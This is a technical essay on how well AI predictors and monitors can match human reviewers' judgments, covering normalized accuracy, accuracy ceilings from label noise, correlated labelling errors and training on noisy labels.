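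On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, the simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 85%.

That figure means the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as the people themselves did two weeks later, not that they got 85% of answers right. It is hard to judge without knowing how well a much simpler predictor would do. A November 2026 revision, which uses a newer model and leaves out 27 questions that resembled those in the interview, makes this comparison possible.

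| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

(Park and colleagues average each person's ratio, which makes some of their published figures a point higher.)

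A predictor that knows nothing about the individual would get 75%. The interview closes about half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closes two thirds of it. This is real progress in predicting individuals, but less than a reader might infer from "92%".

A normalized score can also exceed 100%. If people give their usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time, they will give the same answer twice 82% of the time. A predictor that always gives the usual answer will match 90% of their answers, for a normalized score of 110%. If people instead answered by tossing a coin, they would repeat half of their answers, and a predictor that tossed its own coin would score 100%.

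In their interviews, participants stated or implied their answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes. An overseer's verdicts are probably more like attitudes. Participants also played games in which they chose how to share real money. No simulation based on a description of the person predicted these choices more closely than the average choice did.

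Later work on digital twins, which also simulate particular people, shows that a high normalized score can mean little. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Twins built from it were 72% accurate, compared with about 82% for people repeating their own answers, so their normalized score was 88%. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'.

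| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average difference between the two answers, as a share of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, predicting the midpoint for everyone would score 0.75, slightly better than the twins. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others, which they mostly failed to do.

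Peng and colleagues didn't measure how consistently people answered the new questions. If people's accuracy in repeating their own answers was again about 0.82, the normalized scores would be about 92% for the twins, 90% for the model with no personal information, and 77% for random answers.

The results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, so they did capture something individual. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the survey questions were close to what the simulations already knew about people, while the twins faced new topics. (Three members of Park's team co-founded a company that develops such simulations, after the data collection and first analyses.)

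The developer of an AI overseer could easily report the same kind of baseline, such as the normalized score of a predictor that always approves.

### Predicting what people would think later

Clicks, likes and quick ratings are easy to collect, but people may want a system to follow the judgment they would reach after some research. The research organisation Ought tried to predict these slower judgments, mostly from quick ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* links the project to a plan for training fast AI systems to predict judgments that people reach with more and more help.

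*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements needed rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were claims by American politicians, which people could research online. Each person gave a first answer after 15 or 30 seconds, could revise it after another minute or so, and then had a further three or six minutes to give a final answer. The team collected about 25,000 judgments and tried to predict the final ones.

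| Prediction | Squared error, estimation | Squared error, politics |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm without the true answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average probability for true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The true answer was a worse prediction of the considered human answer than always saying 50%. People were often unsure or wrong, so predicting that they would be certain and correct led to large errors. Knowing the truth still helped with the political claims, where the best forecast was the probability that people typically gave to true claims if the claim was true, or to false claims if it was false.

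Quick answers also seemed useful for predicting final ones. When the team removed about 97% of the final answers to the estimation questions from the training data, the best algorithm's error rose only to 0.112, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage over always answering 50%. But this was a weak test, because people's final answers differed less from their quick ones than the team had hoped. People also had only a few minutes to reflect and could stop early.

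Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably unsuitable for testing such predictions. They couldn't reliably distinguish differences between people from noise. The most successful algorithm on the full data relied on other people's answers to the same question, and did not use the question's text or who was answering. It would therefore be no use for a question nobody had answered, and an overseer's predictor faces new cases all the time. This problem may be easier now because today's language models are far better at interpreting questions than the algorithms of 2018. Training them would still require examples of people changing their minds after real deliberation, which remain expensive to collect.

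### Legitimate variation or error

Which answer to predict also depends on whether people who disagree can both be right, as Chew and colleagues allow. If both can be right, treating either answer as the ground truth discards information.

Plank argues that much of the disagreement in labels is reasonable and calls it "human label variation". The word "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right, but language often supports more than one reading. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," the reply could mean yes or no. Plank cites research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the items in a study of what sentences imply. She accepts that some labels are mistakes, such as slips of attention, and that separating them from reasonable differences is an unsolved problem. She recommends publishing each person's labels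 instead of only the majority's.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest that the type of question should determine which human answer to predict. If people count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they identify what a picture shows, good instructions will settle most cases, but some will remain ambiguous. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is part of what the researcher should measure, although some answers will still be careless.

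Stricter instructions can produce agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement. But the rules also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

This approach works well for oversight if the designer separates questions of fact from questions of value. Whether another copy of the contract exists is a matter of fact, so if M and J disagree about it, they can't both be right. How much risk of losing an old contract is acceptable may depend on what each of them values. If the designer asks only "Is this deletion acceptable?", the designer can't tell from the labels alone which of these the reviewers disagree about.

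What counts as an error is less clear for questions about values. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on AI oversight at Google DeepMind, called humans "definitionally accurate" about human values. A commenter named Charlie objected that people answer differently in different contexts and may reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it, which would be a paradox if people were always accurate.

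Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can misreport their values, for example when they are rushed or have poor incentives. They meant that an AI action is in line with human values only if some human would endorse it under the best conditions, and they conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this. They suggested finding out what people value through deliberation among people from different backgrounds, with AI helping to spot inconsistencies, and not just through quick preference judgments.

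Charlie thought this plan would fail. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument. Some people may also regard their snap judgments as an important part of who they are. Charlie proposed that AI should instead learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. AI could also predict what a committee would say about a proposal at a given time, and if the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without asking people, and pointed out that values change.

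Charlie is right that "accuracy" has no single meaning here. Bridgers and colleagues' definition rules out actions that nobody would endorse, but it doesn't determine the right prediction in a case like the contracts, where three reviewers usually approve and two usually don't. Predicting a committee's answer doesn't remove the difficulty either, because someone must still choose its members, how much time they have and what they read beforehand. Bridgers and colleagues are right that testing the predictions requires real answers, but the predictor's designer must first decide whose answers count and under what conditions.

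## How noise limits measured accuracy

Developers test a predictor by collecting real answers from the people it is meant to predict and counting how many it matches. If those people's answers vary, even the best possible predictor will miss some of them. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected match rate that any predictor can achieve on a given set of items. A developer who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether a score of 80% leaves room for improvement.

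### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of the answers to an item is "yes". A predictor that must give one verdict does best by giving the more common answer, so it matches a share m = max(p, 1 − p) of the answers. Two independent answers to the same item agree with probability

g = p² + (1 − p)² = m² + (1 − m)².

If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, a predictor can match at most 80% of their answers, which it does by always predicting "yes". Two people chosen at random agree only 68% of the time, because the second person, unlike the predictor, sometimes answers "no".

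Most tests contain items with many different values of p, and researchers often know only the average agreement, G. That is enough to put the ceiling within a range:

G ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2.

1. For the lower limit, note that 1 − m is never more than m. So g = m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m) can't be more than m × m + (1 − m) × m, which equals m. The best predictor therefore matches people at least as often as they match each other. The two rates are equal only if an item is unanimous or a coin toss.
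2. For the upper limit, solve the equation for m, which gives m = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2. As agreement rises, m rises more and more slowly. For a given average agreement, the average of m is therefore highest when every item has the same agreement.

If G is 75%, the ceiling is between 75% and 85.4%. The table shows the two extremes and what researchers would see in each case if they collected more answers per item.

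| | Half the items unanimous, half coin tosses | Every item split about 85 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 75% | 75% |
| Three answers all match | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Four answers all match | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Ten answers all match | 50.1% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 75% | 85.4% |

A third answer per item doesn't help to tell the extremes apart. A fourth helps so little that researchers would need about a thousand items to see the difference, but with ten answers per item the difference would be obvious.

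In the PD-L1 courses, pathologists gave the same answer on their second reading of a case 91.4% of the time at the 50% cutoff. If the two readings were independent, a predictor that knew each pathologist's usual answer to each case would match between 91.4% and 95.5% of the readings. If some pathologists remembered cases, the true range could be lower. A predictor that doesn't know who is reading will usually have a lower maximum accuracy, because pathologists also differ consistently from one another. On the most divisive case that Bänfer and colleagues report, a single answer could match at most 51.8% of the participants.

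The range is wider for the contractors who compared AI answers for OpenAI. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 73% and 84%. A reward model that matched 75% of their choices could be at the ceiling or as much as nine points below it.

The ceiling also depends on how the developer scores the predictor. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes between scoring against one randomly chosen person's answer, a majority vote and the full distribution of answers. If every item splits about 85 to 15, the best predictor matches 85.4% of single answers but 97.5% of majority votes among five people. If people answer half the items unanimously and split evenly on the rest, it matches 75% of both, because the majority vote on an evenly split item is as unpredictable as a single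 answer.

### Human agreement as a cap

For yes/no answers, the highest agreement a machine can reach with people is at least as high as people's average agreement with each other. Many researchers instead believe that a machine can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in well-known journals, university lectures and a textbook's slides.

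Richie and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated annotators, who labelled items that differed in a single feature. The chance of a "yes" label rose with the value of that feature. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model then learned from the training labels and predicted the test labels.

Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "yes" labels a predictor finds with the share of its own "yes" answers that match.) The formulas above give nearly the same numbers for percent agreement in this set-up, where two annotators should agree on about 59% of items and the best predictor should match about 68% of their answers.

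Both annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person who labels every test item twice. Measured accuracy can therefore exceed within-person agreement, just as it can exceed between-person agreement, which is why the normalized scores discussed earlier can be above 100%.

In further simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how consistently the annotators answered, how far their standards differed, how much they relied on a feature that the model couldn't see, and whether the model picked its answers partly at random. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the model in only eight of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators used the feature that the model couldn't see, and in seven the model also answered partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and shared the same standard, and the hidden feature was fairly important.

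Differences between the annotators' standards made it easier for the model to agree with them more than they agreed with each other. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, the model learns a standard between the two, so it differs less from each annotator than they differ from each other.

These simulations show that a model can beat human agreement, but they don't show how often real models do. Richie and colleagues chose the settings, so eight out of 54 isn't an estimate of how often models fall short. They cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that beat human agreement. Other systems do worse, including the grading model for professional tasks and the models that judged AI safety proposals. An overseer's predictor may also lack information that reviewers have, such as a company's unwritten rules.

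An AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other has therefore passed a reasonable test, but a better judge may still be possible.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

If researchers knew the exact share p of "yes" answers for each item, they could calculate the ceiling on accuracy. The lowest possible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all items. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that averaging these values over a random sample of items gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error.

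Researchers have to estimate each share from a few labels, which makes the items look more clear-cut than they are. If three people label items by tossing coins, they will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. Estimating from their labels would give the best predictor an error rate of 25% on such items, when the true rate is 50%. For both columns of the earlier table, three labels per item would give an average estimated ceiling of 87.5%, which is higher than either true ceiling. One label per item would give an estimate of 100%, because disagreement can't show up without a second label.

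Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* how quickly this distortion shrinks as each item gets more labels. Ten times as many labels reduce it roughly tenfold for clear items, but only about threefold for items near an even split. For 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each, they calculate that the distortion is less than 0.3 percentage points when the task is to tell animals from other things.

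Even so, the estimated lowest possible error for these images was higher than the error of an existing model, which was wrong only 0.05% of the time. This was possible because the people who supplied the 50 labels saw shrunken images, while the original labels, which researchers had used to score the model, effectively came from larger versions. A ceiling applies only to the people and conditions it was measured with, so one measured with hurried reviewers won't apply to reviewers who have an hour per case.

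With only about three labels per item, an estimate of the lowest possible error can depend more on the method than on the data. Inoshita tried several methods on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that people had labelled by emotion. With seven categories, a typical classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen person's label 38.8% of the time. A method that takes the observed share of each label at face value gave a lowest possible error of 25.8%. A method that corrects for the small number of labels gave 39.1%, which can't be right because the classifier's actual error was lower.

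Estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that no predictor could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share can't exceed 100%. The only conclusion all the methods supported was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Someone who used only one method could have reported either that the problem was solved or that most of the errors were still fixable.

### The ceiling for scores

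Ratings on a scale have a similar ceiling. Think of a rating as the average that an item would receive from many raters, plus noise. The best predictor outputs that average, which we can call T, and can't predict the noise. Its covariance with a single rating is the variance of T, so

highest possible correlation = variance of T / (SD of T × SD of ratings) = SD of T / SD of ratings = √reliability,

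where SD is the standard deviation. The last step works because reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of the ratings.

If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52, as in the 1996 analysis of job performance, the best possible predictor would correlate at 0.72 with one supervisor's ratings. With the newer figure of 0.65, it would correlate at 0.81. So for scores, too, a predictor can correlate better with one person's ratings than two people's ratings correlate with each other. The drop from a perfect correlation is called attenuation. Researchers who study employment tests try to correct for it by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability, which here is the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings.

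Disagreement among raters doesn't necessarily explain a low score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a classifier that estimates how safe a street looks to people. Raters disagreed so much that the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, which limits the correlation with one person's rating to 0.37. Averaging the ratings of each image raised that limit to 0.737, which implies about seven ratings per image. The classifier's correlation with these averages was 0.26. It explained about 7% of their variance when 54% was possible, so most of the shortfall came from the classifier, not the raters.

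A predictor that reaches the ceiling can still be wrong. In the earlier example, three reviewers estimated the percentage of files that somebody still needed, and their average was 8 points too high for every batch. A predictor that gave those averages would have the highest possible correlation with their estimates, 0.81, but would also be 8 points too high every time.

### Matching the label and being right

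Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that benchmarks often confuse how often a model is correct with how often it matches human labels. For yes/no questions that have a correct answer, a short formula connects the two. Let a be the share of items on which the predictor is correct, e the share of labels that are wrong, and c the share of those wrong labels that the predictor copies. It loses credit when it is right and the label is wrong, and gains undeserved credit when it copies a wrong label. So

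measured accuracy = a − e(1 − c) + ec = a − e(1 − 2c).

If the predictor's errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, it copies wrong labels only as often as it makes mistakes in general. Then c = 1 − a, and the formula becomes

measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e).

The table shows four predictors scored against labels of which 10% are wrong.

| Predictor | Correct | Wrong labels copied | Measured accuracy |
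|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Makes independent errors | 98% | 2% | 88.4% |
| Copies half of the human errors, otherwise correct | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Copies every human error, otherwise correct | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The predictor with the highest measured accuracy is correct least often. A developer who chose between the two middle predictors by measured accuracy would pick the one that makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

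A predictor can copy human errors only if they are predictable. If a reviewer misclicks once in ten cases, no model can learn which cases those will be, and the misclicks lower every good predictor's score. But if reviewers regularly approve a certain kind of dangerous command, a model can learn to approve it too. Anthropic's paid testers missed the dangerous command so often that a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched only 13.6% of their responses.

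*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) describes the same pattern for several other measures of accuracy. Independent errors in the reference labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. In one extreme simulation, the classifier was right only half the time, the labels had a 30% error rate, and the classifier shared all of the labels' errors. By the formula above, its measured accuracy would be 50% + 30% = 80%. Random guessing couldn't produce this overlap, but a model trained on the same reviewers' answers might share many of their errors.

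The effect can be large even when the errors overlap only partly. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of a new test that detects 80% of infections and is judged against an older test that misses half of them but never raises a false alarm. The new test's measured detection rate is the correct 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but it rises to 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. Human reviewers and an AI monitor could also overlook the same well-hidden violations, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

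Xu and colleagues argue that researchers can sometimes use labels to prove that a model is more accurate than people, even if nobody knows the correct answers.

1. Two people who are both right must agree. If people also tend to be right about the same items, their average accuracy can't be much higher than the square root of their average agreement.
2. If a model is more likely to be right than to copy the error when a human label is wrong, its true accuracy is at least as high as its measured accuracy. In the formula above, this means that c is less than one half.

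They applied this to a dataset in which five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that the average annotator could be right at most 87.9% of the time, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation. One model matched 91.9% of the majority labels, so they concluded that it was almost certainly better than the average annotator.

The second step is the weak one because it assumes that the model hasn't learned to copy most human errors. Xu and colleagues found that this held on tasks with known answers, such as finding the most common colour in a picture. But the models in that check learned from computer-generated pictures, not people's answers, so they couldn't have picked up human mistakes. The language models learned from human labels, so they could have. Also, some pairs of sentences probably don't have a single correct label. Xu and colleagues recommend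 collecting a small set of correct answers, where possible, to test their assumptions.

Measured accuracy can also be too high because a dataset omits the uncertainty in its labels. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Several doctors had ranked the likely conditions for each photograph, and earlier evaluations had merged their rankings into one answer and treated it as certain. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of answers compatible with the rankings and scored the model against all of them.

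A study of diagnosis from photographs found that the standard method had greatly overstated the model's accuracy. The adjusted results changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the doctors were assumed to be, enough to affect which model looked best. More doctors or better training could remove some of this doubt, but not the doubt that remains when a photograph doesn't show enough to settle the diagnosis.

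### Rare failures

High overall accuracy can hide very poor labels for the events that matter most. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI agent's actions breaks the rules, and reviewers catch 90% of these violations but wrongly flag 2% of acceptable actions. In 100,000 reviews, we would expect them to flag 90 violations and 1,998 acceptable actions. About 98% of their labels would be correct, but only about 4% of the actions they flagged would be violations.

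| | Labelled a violation | Labelled acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable action | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

About 98% of all labels are right, but about 96% of the "violation" labels are wrong (1,998 out of 2,088).

With these labels, a developer could hardly tell a perfect monitor from a useless one. A monitor that identified every action correctly would match 97.99% of the labels, and one that never flagged anything would match 97.91%. If the developer looked only at the actions labelled as violations, the perfect monitor would seem to catch 4% of them.

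This problem would also arise in the counterfactual loop, but more slowly. At ten real reviews a day, reviewers would see a real violation about once every 100 days but raise a false alarm about once every five days.

If the developer knows the reviewers' error rates, the true number of violations can be recovered:

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

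Here that gives (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is correct. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for medical tests, and others that correct the apparent accuracy of a new test.

When violations are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. If the real false alarm rate were 1.9% and the developer assumed 2%, the formula would give about −14 violations per 100,000 actions instead of 100. Estimating the false alarm rate that precisely requires many actions whose true status is known.

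A second reviewer can help more. If another reviewer with the same error rates independently checked every flagged action, both would flag 81 real violations and about 40 acceptable actions, so about two thirds of the actions they both flagged would be real violations. But if the same harmless actions look dangerous to both reviewers, the second will repeat the first's false alarms and the labels will hardly improve.

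### What one label per item can show

A developer who has one real human answer for each item in a random sample can estimate how often a predictor matches the chosen reviewers, compare two predictors by that rate, and check whether the predicted probabilities of human answers are calibrated. No predictor can be expected to beat the accuracy ceiling, so a high score on new items is also evidence that the ceiling is at least about that high.

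With only one human label per item, a developer can't tell whether a mismatch between the AI's prediction and the label came from a bad prediction or an unusual human answer, or which of the two was right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) make this point about human checks of AI answers in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Suppose reviewers mark 80% of a model's answers as correct. If they accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the model is right about 82% of the time. If they accept 99% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, it is right only about 68% of the time. The labels would look the same in both cases, and labeling more answers once each wouldn't help. The developer needs assumptions about the reviewers, several reviews of each answer, or adjudication, in which an expert or a panel decides what the label should have been.

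Ushio and colleagues show that one label per item is enough to estimate the ceiling on measured accuracy if the items also have scores that correctly rank them from least to most likely to get a "yes".

1. Sort the items by score.
2. Find the probabilities that best fit the labels without ever decreasing along the list. This in effect pools the labels of neighbouring items.
3. Average min(p, 1 − p) over the items to get the lowest possible error.

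The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but their order matters a lot. Suppose half the items always get "yes" and half always get "no", so the lowest possible error is zero. A model that gives every item a 50% chance of "yes" is perfectly calibrated, but estimating the lowest possible error from its forecasts would give 50%. A developer who estimated the accuracy ceiling from a predictor's own forecasts could therefore conclude that people's answers are unpredictable when the predictor is actually weak.

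Repeated answers help estimate the ceiling on measured accuracy without such a score. Agreement between one person's repeated answers limits how well a predictor can match that person, while agreement between different people limits how well one verdict can match the group. Repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that people make every time, but adjudication can, unless the adjudicators make it too.

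Adjudicators should check some of the labels that nobody has questioned. Suppose reviewers reject 500 of 10,000 actions and approve the other 9,500. Adjudicators examine a random 100 of the rejections and overturn 60, then examine a random 500 of the approvals and overturn five. Scaled up, that is about 300 wrong rejections and 95 wrong approvals. The estimated number of unacceptable actions is therefore 295, made up of the 200 correct rejections and the 95 wrong approvals. If the adjudicators had checked only rejections, they would have estimated 200.

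*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends this idea to three levels. An AI model labels every item, people label a random sample, and adjudicators decide a random part of that sample. The adjudicated cases are used to correct the human labels, which are used to correct the AI's. Adjudicators can concentrate on items that reviewers disagreed about, provided that every item in the sample has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In simulations, using the ordinary human labels as well as the adjudicated ones reduced the typical error of the final estimates by 10% to 17%. The method treats the adjudicators' decisions as correct by definition, so it can't detect their biases.

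Adjudication is expensive, so a developer might use the trusted labels to measure an AI judge's error rates and then let the judge check everything else. This often wastes labels. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Only six pairings would have required fewer trusted labels with this approach than with checking a random sample of the model's answers.

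When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy through this judge would have taken about four times as many trusted labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

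## What noisy answers do to a trained predictor

A good predictor loses a point when a test label is wrong, but wrong labels do less harm in training. If people make different mistakes on similar items, the mistakes partly cancel out, and the predictor can become more accurate than the people who supplied the labels.

### Models that beat their judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) demonstrated this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each read 861 psychiatric patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patients from least to most psychotic. The patients already had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scales that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

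For 25 of the 29 psychologists, this simple model matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg chose the weights using a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation was that psychologists get bored, tired or distracted, and a formula doesn't. His equations allow a rough check, because they split a judge's accuracy into two parts:

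judge's correlation = (model's correlation × consistency) + accuracy that the model misses.

Consistency means how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own model, and it averaged 0.77. The first part is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second was about 0.05. Replacing a typical psychologist with the model gained about 0.07 on the first part and lost the 0.05 from the second. That loss presumably came from real knowledge that a weighted sum can't express, such as knowing when an unusual combination of scales matters.

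A model of one person removes occasion noise but keeps much of that person's stable pattern noise. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings reduces both kinds of noise. The average had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model. A model of the average did slightly worse (0.33), probably because little random variation was left to remove.

Neither method removes mistakes that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. A simple formula based on the real diagnoses reached 0.44, so making the judgments consistent still left a lot of room for improvement.

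Later reviews mostly agree that models of people's judgments are more accurate than the people themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for the models. They calculated the models' figure from the same judgments used to build the models, so it is probably too high. The models' advantage was larger when people were less consistent or less experienced.

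The advantage of models over people also varies by task. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) likewise found in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that models did better on average, but with several exceptions. In one study, people's estimates of patients' IQ from inkblot tests had correlations with the real scores that were 0.14 to 0.19 higher than those of their models. In another study of the same task, the models did slightly better.

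The models' success may also depend less on what they learned from the judges than it seems. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even weighted sums with random weights beat real judges, provided each piece of information counts in the right direction. In a graduate admissions example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, weighting three facts about each student equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. Some of Goldberg's models may therefore have beaten the judges because almost any sensible formula would have.

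An AI predictor is much more flexible than a weighted sum, so it can also learn the noise. Even Goldberg's models learned noise when they had too few labels. At one site with 200 patients, models built from 66 patients beat 97% of the psychologists on the remaining patients, but models built from 33 beat only 62%. A large neural network can memorise individual mistakes unless it has enough labels or its developer limits how closely it fits them.

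Unlike a weighted sum, an AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same output, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a judge has an 80% chance of approving an output each time, two verdicts on it will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Reporting the 80% as a score instead of giving a verdict would avoid this. Turning off the randomness makes the verdict more repeatable, but rewording the instructions may still change it.

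### The cost of random mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out when labeling mistakes cancel out. In their model, each label is flipped independently with the same probability e, which is below one half. The learner picks the candidate rule that contradicts the fewest labels.

Suppose a rule is wrong on a share d of items. By the earlier formula for independent errors, the share of labels it contradicts is

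e + d(1 − 2e).

This is lowest when d is zero, so the correct rule still fits best. But noise shrinks its lead by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a number of labels that is always enough:

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²),

where N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the developer will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The table compares the correct rule with one that is wrong on 10% of items.

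| Labels flipped | Labels the correct rule matches | Labels the other rule matches | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 75% | 70% | 4 times |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 25 times |

Better learning methods can't, in general, avoid the need for extra examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples must grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2e)², even for a learner that uses a quantum computer.

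A developer can estimate the factor from agreement. If two people each make random mistakes at rate e, they agree with probability A = e² + (1 − e)², so (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1 and the factor is 1/(2A − 1). It would be 2.2 for OpenAI's contractors, who agreed about 73% of the time, and 3.8 for Anthropic's researchers and its online workers, who agreed 63% of the time. These increases would be manageable if random mistakes were the only reason for disagreement.

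In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues extend this idea to labels with more than two categories and use the estimated error rates to correct the training. They assume that all annotators have the same error rates and make mistakes independently. If annotators make the same mistake, they agree with each other, and the method underestimates how often they are wrong.

Angluin and Laird's result also requires that the correct rule is among the candidates and that the learner can find the one that best fits the labels. They showed that this search can be impractically slow even with enough labels.

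### Mistakes that depend on the item

Real reviewers make more mistakes on some items than on others. Let e(x) be the chance that the label for item x is wrong. A rule that judges x correctly contradicts the label with probability e(x), and a rule that misjudges x contradicts it with probability 1 − e(x). Misjudging x therefore adds 1 − 2e(x) to the expected number of contradictions, which is very little if reviewers are nearly guessing.

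Suppose no available rule is perfect, and the learner must choose between two.

- Rule A is wrong on 6% of items, all of them easy ones that reviewers always label correctly. These mistakes add 6 percentage points to the labels it contradicts.
- Rule B is wrong on 10% of items, all of them hard ones that reviewers mislabel 40% of the time. These mistakes add only 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 points.

Training would favour B, although it makes more mistakes. More labels would only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

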